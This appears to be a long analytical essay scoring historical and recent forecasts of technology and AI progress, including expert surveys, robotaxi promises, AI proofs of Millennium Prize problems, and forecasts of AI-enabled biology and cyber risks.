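The main difficulty is distance. With perfect optics, a laser spot is roughly as wide as the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the mirror. A laser in space with a wavelength of 2.7 micrometres and a ten-metre mirror makes a spot about 80 centimetres wide on a missile 3,000 kilometres away. A ship's laser with a wavelength of one micrometre and a 30-centimetre mirror makes a spot about 7 millimetres wide on a drone two kilometres away. At equal power, the ship's laser heats each square centimetre almost 15,000 times as fast.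 To match a 30-kilowatt laser on the ship, the one in space would need more than 400 megawatts. In practice, air and vibration widen the ship's beam, but the gap is still very large.

The US Air Force shot down a drone with a laser in 1973, ten years before Reagan's speech. The US military did not field a laser weapon until 2014, when the Navy put a 30-kilowatt laser, built from six commercial welding lasers, on the USS *Ponce*. Israel used lasers against drones in combat in 2024, and in December 2025 its armed forces received Iron Beam, a more powerful laser for stopping rockets, mortar shells and drones.

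Ballistic missiles have proved much harder to shoot down with lasers. In February 2010 a laser aboard a Boeing 747 destroyed one in a test, about eight years later than planned. The Pentagon ended the programme the next year. Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, had said that the aircraft would need a laser 20 to 30 times as powerful to fire from a useful distance. As of late 2026, no country was publicly known to have fielded a laser that could destroy ballistic missiles from such a distance. Someone who said in 1983 that laser defence against nuclear missiles was at least forty years away was therefore right. Someone who said then that a laser able to shoot down anything at all was at least thirty years away would also have been right, by about a year, if the forecast is judged by when such a laser was first fielded.

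### Human-level machines within twenty years

Herbert Simon, who had also predicted that a computer would win the chess championship within ten years, forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this to a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016) dates it to 1960. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant a machine with human-level intelligence, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as work on rough ground and face-to-face service.

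The context is only a partial defense of the forecast. Comparative advantage depends on relative cost. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary may still hire one, because the lawyer's time is better spent on law. Simon could therefore expect people to keep some jobs while believing that machines would be able to do them. Machines could not do all human work by 1980 or 1985, and they still can't, so the waiting-time ratio is below about 0.3.

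The most quoted forecast of the period is poorly sourced. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The journalist, Brad Darrach, made other mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that a robot could explore the Moon for months, when it could barely travel down a straight corridor. But Minsky had certainly been optimistic. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

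I. J. Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker, kept changing his forecast for advanced machine intelligence. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he expected machines to take over scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. His best guesses were 20, 16 and 24 years away when he made them.

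Other researchers expected a longer wait. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% thought that computers with adult human intelligence would arrive within twenty years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Nearly three quarters were therefore right that it would take more than twenty years. The largest group was also right that it would take more than fifty, since no such system existed in 2022. These long forecasts held up, and nobody had selected them for having failed. But they count as only one success, because all of the roughly fifty people who made them were forecasting the same event.

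### Who publishes a forecast?

The forecasts that people chose to publish give a different impression from the 1972 survey. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). More than a third expected it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, the most common range. Experts' dates were similar to non-experts' and to those of earlier predictions that had already failed. This gives little reason to trust experts' forecasts, though it doesn't show that experts know nothing, since the forecasters may have been reading one another's predictions.

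Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions in a later version of the collection came from three groups. Five were by the first AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit circle of futurists who had met in the 1990s, and 23 by people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The collectors had worked for an institute with ties to those futurists. Someone searching among ordinary machine-learning researchers might have found quite different dates.

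People who expect success soon also have more reason to publish. A researcher who expects human-level AI in twenty years has a reason to write an article or ask for money, while one who expects nothing for a century will probably write about something else. Suppose that 27 of 100 researchers expect success within twenty years, the same share as in the 1972 survey. If one in three of them publishes a date, but only one in twenty of the others does, the literature will contain about nine short forecasts and four long ones. A reader would conclude that about 70% of the field was optimistic. AI Impacts did find that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than voluntary public statements.

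AI researchers seem to have overpromised less consistently than is usually claimed. According to Muehlhauser, optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, when some of the field's founders thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. But the vast majority of early publications gave no timetable, and after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. Researchers themselves introduced the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel to warn colleagues that inflated expectations could lead to a collapse of support.

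### Dreyfus and the methods of his day

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, was the best-known early sceptic of artificial intelligence. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND, he noted that a ten-year-old novice had beaten a chess program. Two years later a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology beat Dreyfus. His opponents enjoyed this, but he had only described how badly existing programs played.

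Dreyfus made a more serious mistake about how a machine could play well. He thought that a good player first senses which part of the board matters and only then works through the moves. He argued that a program that could only work through moves would have too many possibilities to consider. He may well have been right about people, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by working through moves.

Dreyfus did better on AI as a whole. He argued that the methods of the 1960s, which relied on explicit rules and searching through symbols, would not lead to general intelligence. By the late 1970s researchers had found that those methods worked poorly outside simplified problems. Muehlhauser judges the critique largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons", and thinks AI researchers mostly ignored or misrepresented it. Dreyfus's careless wording made this easier. He often wrote that something was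 impossible for a digital computer when his argument covered only one way of programming it. That broader claim was wrong, because neural networks run on digital computers too.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said something similar more carefully in 1961. He thought that recognizing patterns and translating languages might need a new kind of computer in which no single component had an easily described job, which is a fair description of a modern neural network. He was also right in 1963 not to expect spectacular results from simulated networks of nerve cells "within the next decade or two", barring a breakthrough in the study of the brain.

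### Radiologists and driverless taxis

More recent experts have also been too optimistic. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a Toronto audience in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

AI did become useful for reading scans. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported breast screening found 29% more cancers than standard screening and cut the image-reading workload by 44%. But radiologists also choose which scans to do, talk to patients and doctors, and carry out procedures. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. That year Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. His forecast about image-reading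 was somewhat early, and his advice would have made a shortage of doctors worse.

Car companies made more dated promises. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has tracked twenty predictions by industry executives that he copied from a web page in March 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that none had come true, even late. One was by the chairman of Daimler, who said in 2014 that fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025. His successor announced a "reality check" in 2019.

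Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, kept making new promises about robotaxis after earlier ones had failed. In April 2019 he said Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 (Brooks, *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, 2020). In 2025 he said Tesla's robotaxi service would reach half of the US population by the end of that year. By July 2026 it covered only a few cities in Texas and Florida (BNN Bloomberg, *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, 2026).

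Driverless taxis do exist, however. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven more than 220 million miles autonomously by the end of March 2026. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported in September that Waymo's service had reached 14 cities. In California alone, it completed 1.53 million driverless rides that month, up 50% on a year earlier, though nearly half of its miles there over the whole quarter were without a passenger. The executives' 2017 promises were therefore premature rather than impossible.

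### Brooks's dates

Brooks also makes forecasts of his own that are unusually easy to score. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of predictions, many in the form "no earlier than" a given year, and promised to review them every January until 2050. He reasoned that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after it first works. His example was a German van that drove itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway in 1987. Thirty years later, cars with nobody inside had only just appeared on public roads in Phoenix. "Decades away" would have been a good forecast for driverless taxis in 1987, even though the basic driving already worked.

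Brooks's tables contain 23 "no earlier than" dates before 2030. By mid-2026, 17 had passed. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks judged the other six ahead of time because he saw no chance of the events happening before those dates. He doesn't concede that any of the 23 events came early, though an outside judge might dispute one or two. For instance, he predicted driverless delivery vehicles no earlier than 2023, but the company Nuro began delivering pizzas with them in one part of Houston in 2021.

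Several of his forecasts were too optimistic. He expected weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, but neither company in the business was flying passengers that summer. He also predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. Their share was below 8.5% in 2025, though some readers had thought his forecast pessimistic.

The clearest failure is Brooks's forecast that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. The forecast wait was 14 years and the actual wait was about six and a half, a ratio of 2.2. Brooks accepts that the service "looks and feels like" the one he described, but he does not accept that he was wrong, because people still help the cars remotely and Waymo restricts where the cars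 stop.

Remote help does matter. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars asked staff for confirmation at so many dark traffic lights that replies were delayed and cars blocked junctions. But the staff advise the cars and don't steer them, and they may step in less often than Brooks supposes. He writes that people believe it happens every few miles. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives state regulator figures of 4.9 stops for remote help per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles, although the cars may also get help without stopping.

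Brooks also scored his forecasts inconsistently. He had forecast that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. When he scored that forecast in 2026, he agreed to count services like Waymo's, which made the test harder for him but did not change the result. He did not count them for his 2032 forecast, which they would have refuted.

Brooks's record is good evidence against the executives' promises, but weaker evidence that long forecasts are safe. A "no earlier than" date can be wrong only if the event happens sooner, and all 23 dates were at most ten years away. The taxi forecast extended further ahead, and it was wrong by the ordinary meaning of its words. The tables also omit some developments that happened. Brooks predicted that AI's "next big thing" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models, which took off in 2023, as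 fulfilling that prediction. But he admits he had no idea what it would be, and his tables gave no date for programs that write software.

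## How have forecasts of AI progress since 2016 fared?

Rodney Brooks judged his own dated predictions. Surveys of AI forecasters are less open to dispute, because they attach probabilities to tasks with written definitions and outsiders can score the answers. AI researchers' forecasts from 2016 held up fairly well for the first six years. Their forecasts from 2022 and 2023 put progress in language and mathematics much later than it came, but some of the robots they expected by now have not appeared.

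### The researcher surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in California, surveyed people who had recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. It received 352 replies in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, with response rates of 15% to 21%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared the 2023 respondents with non-respondents and found no strong bias, although researchers in industry were less likely to reply.

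The 2016 survey covered 32 specific tasks, and the 2023 survey added seven more. Each person in 2023 gave forecasts for only four tasks, so about 250 people answered for each one. They estimated when the task would be "feasible", meaning that a top lab with ample money and staff could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try. A task can therefore be feasible up to a year before anyone demonstrates it, or without anyone attempting it, so the lack of a demonstration doesn't prove that a task is infeasible.

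Half of the respondents named the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The headline date is the year the average curve reaches 50%. The form of the question made a large difference. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, answers to the first form implied an even chance within 17 years, and answers to the second implied an even chance within 34.

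### Scoring the 2016 answers

By February 2023, enough time had passed to start scoring the forecasts. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) used the researchers' median answers to calculate the probability that each of the 32 tasks would be feasible within five and a half years of the survey. It then allowed one more year for a lab to do the task in public, to match the definition of "feasible". The probabilities added up to about nine tasks, and Levermore judged that AI had achieved ten.

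Some of these judgements were close, and Levermore's 90% range for the number of tasks met was 7 to 15. One task was to write a history essay that would get high marks at secondary school. A history teacher gave an essay by ChatGPT 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high mark, so Levermore did not count the task as met.

The probabilities also matched the outcomes reasonably well. AI had achieved the one task that the researchers gave at least a 90% chance, winning at poker, along with three of the seven they gave between 50% and 90%, and six of the 24 they gave a lower chance. The Brier score was 0.21, after Levermore corrected an initial 0.19. The researchers judged the overall pace about right, since their score would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

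The experts were much worse at predicting which tasks AI would do first. A forecaster who gave every task the same 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the experts. About 70% of the experts' penalty came from six tasks that they had considered unlikely but AI had done, such as transcribing speech, writing simple Python code and answering open-ended questions. Levermore concluded that AI had moved faster than expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

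### The panel that put finished tasks in the future

Alexander scored the 2016 answers separately and was even more impressed. AI had done six tasks before their median forecast date and had failed to do six by theirs, the even split an unbiased panel should produce. But when Alexander applied the same test to the 2022 survey, which had the same questions and mostly different respondents, the forecasts were badly wrong.

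By early 2023 AI had met nine of the tasks, all before the 2022 panel's median dates. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being met so soon. Those low probabilities matter more than the count of early arrivals, which shows little because a task met within months of a survey is almost bound to be early.

AI had already achieved some of the nine when the panel answered. The program Pluribus beat top poker professionals in 2019, but the 2022 panel didn't expect a champion-level poker program until 2027. Programs could write simple sorting code and group unfamiliar images by 2021, but the panel expected both in 2025.

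Respondents might reasonably have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and that the question must mean something harder. Alexander could check this explanation because OpenAI released ChatGPT about four months after the survey closed, and his judges decided that it met five more tasks. No system had done these tasks when the panel answered, so the explanation doesn't apply to them. The panel still put them four to ten years away, although all five were already feasible under the survey's own definition.

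The 2022 panel had six more years of evidence than the 2016 panel, but its forecast date for the typical task was three years later. ChatGPT then changed some experts' expectations. Grace and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2023 the forecast dates for 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier, and the average date across all 32 moved one year earlier. The date for machines that outperform people at everything moved from 2060 to 2047. The 2023 panel still made the clearest error in the series.

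### A prize problem in under three years

For one task added in 2023, an AI system would receive several mathematical questions that had stayed open for a long time (the survey gave the Millennium Prize problems as an example) and would have to "solve one without more input from humans". The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000. The aggregate forecast gave AI a 50% chance of completing the task within 27 years, the longest wait for any of the 39 tasks.

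AI did it in less than three. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and nobody knew whether they allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that they do when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, running at once, found the proof in 88 hours. Another 17 hours produced a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

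The wait was 2.9 years, so the waiting-time ratio is 9.3. It rises to about 14 if the problem became feasible a year before the proof, as the survey's definition allows.

In the panel's defense, the agents did get more input from humans. OpenAI's staff gave different groups different versions of the problem, moved agents over from other prize problems, and used a coding tool to pass the best ideas between groups. But the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results, so people were managing the work more than doing the mathematics. The same effort also settled a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, with nearly 100 agents in about 50 hours. OpenAI mentions no such guidance in that case, and the Euler question was also a long-standing problem, though not one of the seven prize problems.

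Quanta Magazine reports that the agents relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The survey did not rule out building on earlier work, which human mathematicians also do.

The second result was more famous, but it fits the survey's wording less well because a mathematician and an AI model worked on it together. The Navier–Stokes proof is therefore the better test of the forecast. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Alpöge as having found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*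 (Williams, 2026), independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Grace and colleagues show the spread of the panel's answers for this task only as a bar on a chart. But if the chance of a solution was the same every year, an even chance within 27 years implies about a 7% chance within 2.9 years. On that assumption, the panel considered an early solution unlikely but possible. People who read only "27 years" in a summary would not have known this.

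Forecasters with far more recent evidence did little better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Tetlock and Karger (2025) asked 339 experts about an easier standard, which required AI only to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040 and a 20% chance by 2030, the latter according to Bazir in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. AI met this standard ten months after the paper came out.

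Users of the forecasting website Metaculus were predicting when an AI working independently would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, and peer review is slow, but it doesn't usually take nine years. A question with 230 forecasters, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI* (2020), came closer. Its forecast was 38% in November 2025.

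### Every long forecast in the surveys

A single spectacular miss, like the famous ones about flight and atomic energy, could be unrepresentative. The surveys are better evidence because they give a complete list of tasks that a panel placed at least twenty years away. There are five, excluding questions about whole occupations and human-level AI. The 2022 survey adds none because its median forecasts for tasks were all 15 years or less.

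| Task | Survey and wait forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | 2023: 27 years | Met in September 2026, ratio 9.3 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates | 2016: 35 years | Met by November 2025, ratio about 3.7 |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2016: 50 years; 2023: 22 years | Disputable |
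| Write a novel good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 2016: 30 years | No known case |
| Translate a newly discovered language from one bilingual document | 2016: 20 years | Not met as worded |

A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam mathematics exam, on which the best student had scored 90.

It is hard to judge whether the theorem task has been met. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is obviously fit for a top journal, but the survey also required the system to work "routinely and autonomously" and to think of the theorems itself. Riemann proposed the hypothesis, and the Clay Institute posed the Navier–Stokes question. If the task counts as met, the ratio for the 2023 forecast is about 7.

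AI achieved at least two of the five tasks, and perhaps three, within ten years of the forecast. This is closer to a base rate for long forecasts than anything in the older studies, because nobody chose the tasks for having surprised people. But five is a very small sample, and the ones achieved early are all in mathematics, so a single unexpected advance could explain them.

The 2016 panel also deserves some credit for its probabilities. It gave each of its four long tasks roughly a 10% chance, or less, of being feasible by now. If the tasks were independent, there was up to a 34% chance that at least one would be feasible this early, so the Putnam result alone does not discredit the forecasts. Counting the theorem task as well would make two, and the chance of two or more was only about 5%.

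### The 2022 tournament

Surveys take a few minutes, and most respondents have no record as forecasters. The 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 spent months making forecasts and trying to change one another's minds. Some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. Others were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term questions.

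By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores. Both the superforecasters and the AI experts underestimated AI. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025.

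Three other questions were about language models' scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and the experts gave 24.6%. The four errors are related, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all of them. They are still evidence against the idea that skilled generalists can correct experts' errors about AI, because the generalists were further off here.

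The same people were too optimistic about clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times. The participants expected too little from AI but too much from industrial equipment, which has to be financed and built, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

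Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat either of two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but not by enough to show an advantage over extending the trend. In computer chess, extending a trend had also matched the accuracy of the typical specialist.

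This success partly reflects the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions. A trend line also requires past measurements, which do not exist for a question about the first solution of a prize problem.

Participants who scored well on the 38 short-term questions were no more or less worried about catastrophes by 2100 than those who scored badly. The organisers therefore couldn't use short-term accuracy to judge whose views of the distant future to trust, as they had hoped to.

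### One year ahead

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to predict where AI would stand at the end of that year. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected very fast progress, with half thinking that machines would outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, published the results with the survey's organisers in 2026.

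| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
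| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for research and mathematics were almost exact. The mathematics forecast is less impressive than it looks, because at about the same time OpenAI announced a model that had already raised the score to 24%. Forecasters missed by more on computer security. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and chemical risk, which it did.

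Forecasters underestimated revenue more than anything else, even though they were among the most enthusiastic people to ask. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, since the three companies were earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But applying the 3.4-fold growth that forecasters expected to the correct starting figure gives about $22 billion, still well below actual revenue.

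The forecasters also overestimated how much the public would worry, so their forecasts were not too low for everything outside the laboratory. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results a year ahead no more accurately than those who expected such machines later. The survey therefore doesn't show which group is right about the next ten years.

### Robots and Angry Birds

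The 2016 researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker within five and a half years, and were 90% sure that this would be feasible within ten. Those ten years ended in 2026. Robots can fold clothes, but none is publicly known to have met that standard. If this is still not feasible, the ratio is about 0.5 and falling. The researchers also gave even odds that a general-purpose robot would be able to build any LEGO set from its instructions by 2026, which also appears not to have happened.

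Robots have made better progress at running. In April 2026, news reports credited a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Honor with finishing a half marathon in Beijing in about 50 minutes, well under the human record. A robot that can hold that pace should beat the fastest human runners in the survey's five-kilometre race through city streets. The 2016 panel predicted that this would take ten years, which looks about right. The 2022 panel pushed the date back to 2032.

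In 2023 the researchers considered another physical job, installing the electrical wiring in a new house without human help. They gave machines an even chance of doing it within 17 years, ten years sooner than they forecast for solving a great mathematical problem. No robot is known to have wired a house yet, so the mathematical problem came first.

A few of the unmet tasks are poor measures of what AI can do. In 2016 the panel was 90% sure that within six years a program could beat the best human players of Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult. None had done so when Alexander checked in 2023. Another task was to beat the best Go players after training on only about 50,000 games, as many as those players have played. AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million. Feasibility depends on what a well-funded lab could do in a year if it tried, and the labs have had little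 reason to try either task.

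## What was forecast about dangerous AI capabilities, and what happened?

There are fewer forecasts about dangerous AI capabilities than about games or benchmarks, and those with known outcomes covered only a few years. In biology, forecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to match leading virologists on a written test, but they greatly overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. In computer security, Britain's official analysts thought in 2025 that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely to appear by 2027. In December 2026, AI models broke into a hardened test network without human help, though nobody was defending it.

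### The virology test

Around the start of 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming AI had gained various abilities. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*).

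The test consists of hard questions about diagnosing and fixing problems in virology experiments. Virologists who could search the internet correctly answered an average of 22.1% of questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, and it beat 94% of the virologists when given the same questions.

Most of the forecasters thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had matched it by April 2025, a few months after the survey, so the waiting-time ratio is above 10. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached the survey's threshold for long written answers to questions about biological threats. Most experts had expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

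The researchers tested teams of virologists only after the survey, so the forecasters had to guess the human score as well as the AI's. Some of their error may have come from overestimating the virologists' score.

The risk estimates are much harder to score. Taken literally, they imply that the risk rose to 1.5% a year once o3 had matched the top team. But in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people in the second half of 2025, whose median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%. The two panels had different members. The later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should have raised the estimate if anything. The earlier experts may have overestimated how much the test mattered, or an ability may seem more alarming when it is hypothetical than when a model has it.

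The events of 2028 won't settle which estimate is right. A year without such an epidemic is 99.7% likely under the lower estimate and 98.5% likely under the higher one, so it would take about 57 years without one to halve the odds in favour of the higher estimate. Even a long period without an epidemic could mean either that AI never enabled many non-experts to make influenza virus or that safeguards worked. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to do so, but at 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards hard to bypass and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

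### The laboratory trial

Parry and her colleagues had surveyed those 77 people mainly to get forecasts of an experiment by Active Site, a research nonprofit. The experiment was designed to measure uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of these participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

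The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching them. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Scientists who did not know which participants had used AI judged the results. The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

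Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, and five of the 76 without it. The table compares these results with the median forecasts.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst forecasts, even though they knew the work best. Biosecurity experts did better than the virologists but worse than the superforecasters. However, there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

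The trial is strong evidence against the predicted 27% success rate with AI, which would have produced four or fewer successes among 77 people only about one time in a million. The predicted 12% rate without AI is still plausible, since it would produce five or fewer successes among 76 people about one time in ten. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial's estimate of the ratio between the two rates is imprecise. The forecasters expected AI to multiply the success rate by about 2.3. The measured ratio was 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial doesn't quite exclude the effect they predicted.

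Other results suggested that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and on one of them 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Modest help is more likely than none, and very large help is unlikely.

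When 65 of the forecasters learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Why the test and the laboratory disagree

On the virology test, an expert has already noticed the problem and described it in the question. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to tell the AI, recognise a bad answer, and carry out a good one by hand. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares this to the difference between memorising a driver's manual and driving a car. A single weakness also mattered more in the laboratory, because participants who failed any one of the three core tasks failed the main measure, however well they did on the others.

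About 40% of participants never uploaded a picture to the models, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

AI helped beginners much more with work done entirely on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without it, and that they outdid experts on some tasks. The participants in the laboratory may have been stopped by a lack of hands-on skill, which text can't supply.

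*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the laboratory participants' conversations with AI, suggests a different explanation for part of the result. It examined one planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. About half of the AI users who reached this step went into the laboratory with a plan that could not have worked, and the models had often given them wrong advice. Among those with a workable plan, as many as 41% succeeded at the hands-on part that followed. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

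So the trial's result depended on both the beginners' manual skill and the errors of mid-2025 models, and only the models have changed since. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That is reasonable, but better answers on one planning step don't guarantee that more people would complete all three tasks.

### What newer models can do in biology

No laboratory trial of the same size with 2026 models is publicly known. A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains that such evidence tends to be out of date because a trial takes months, while companies usually plan to release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it. Four leading models came out while the participants were still in the laboratory.

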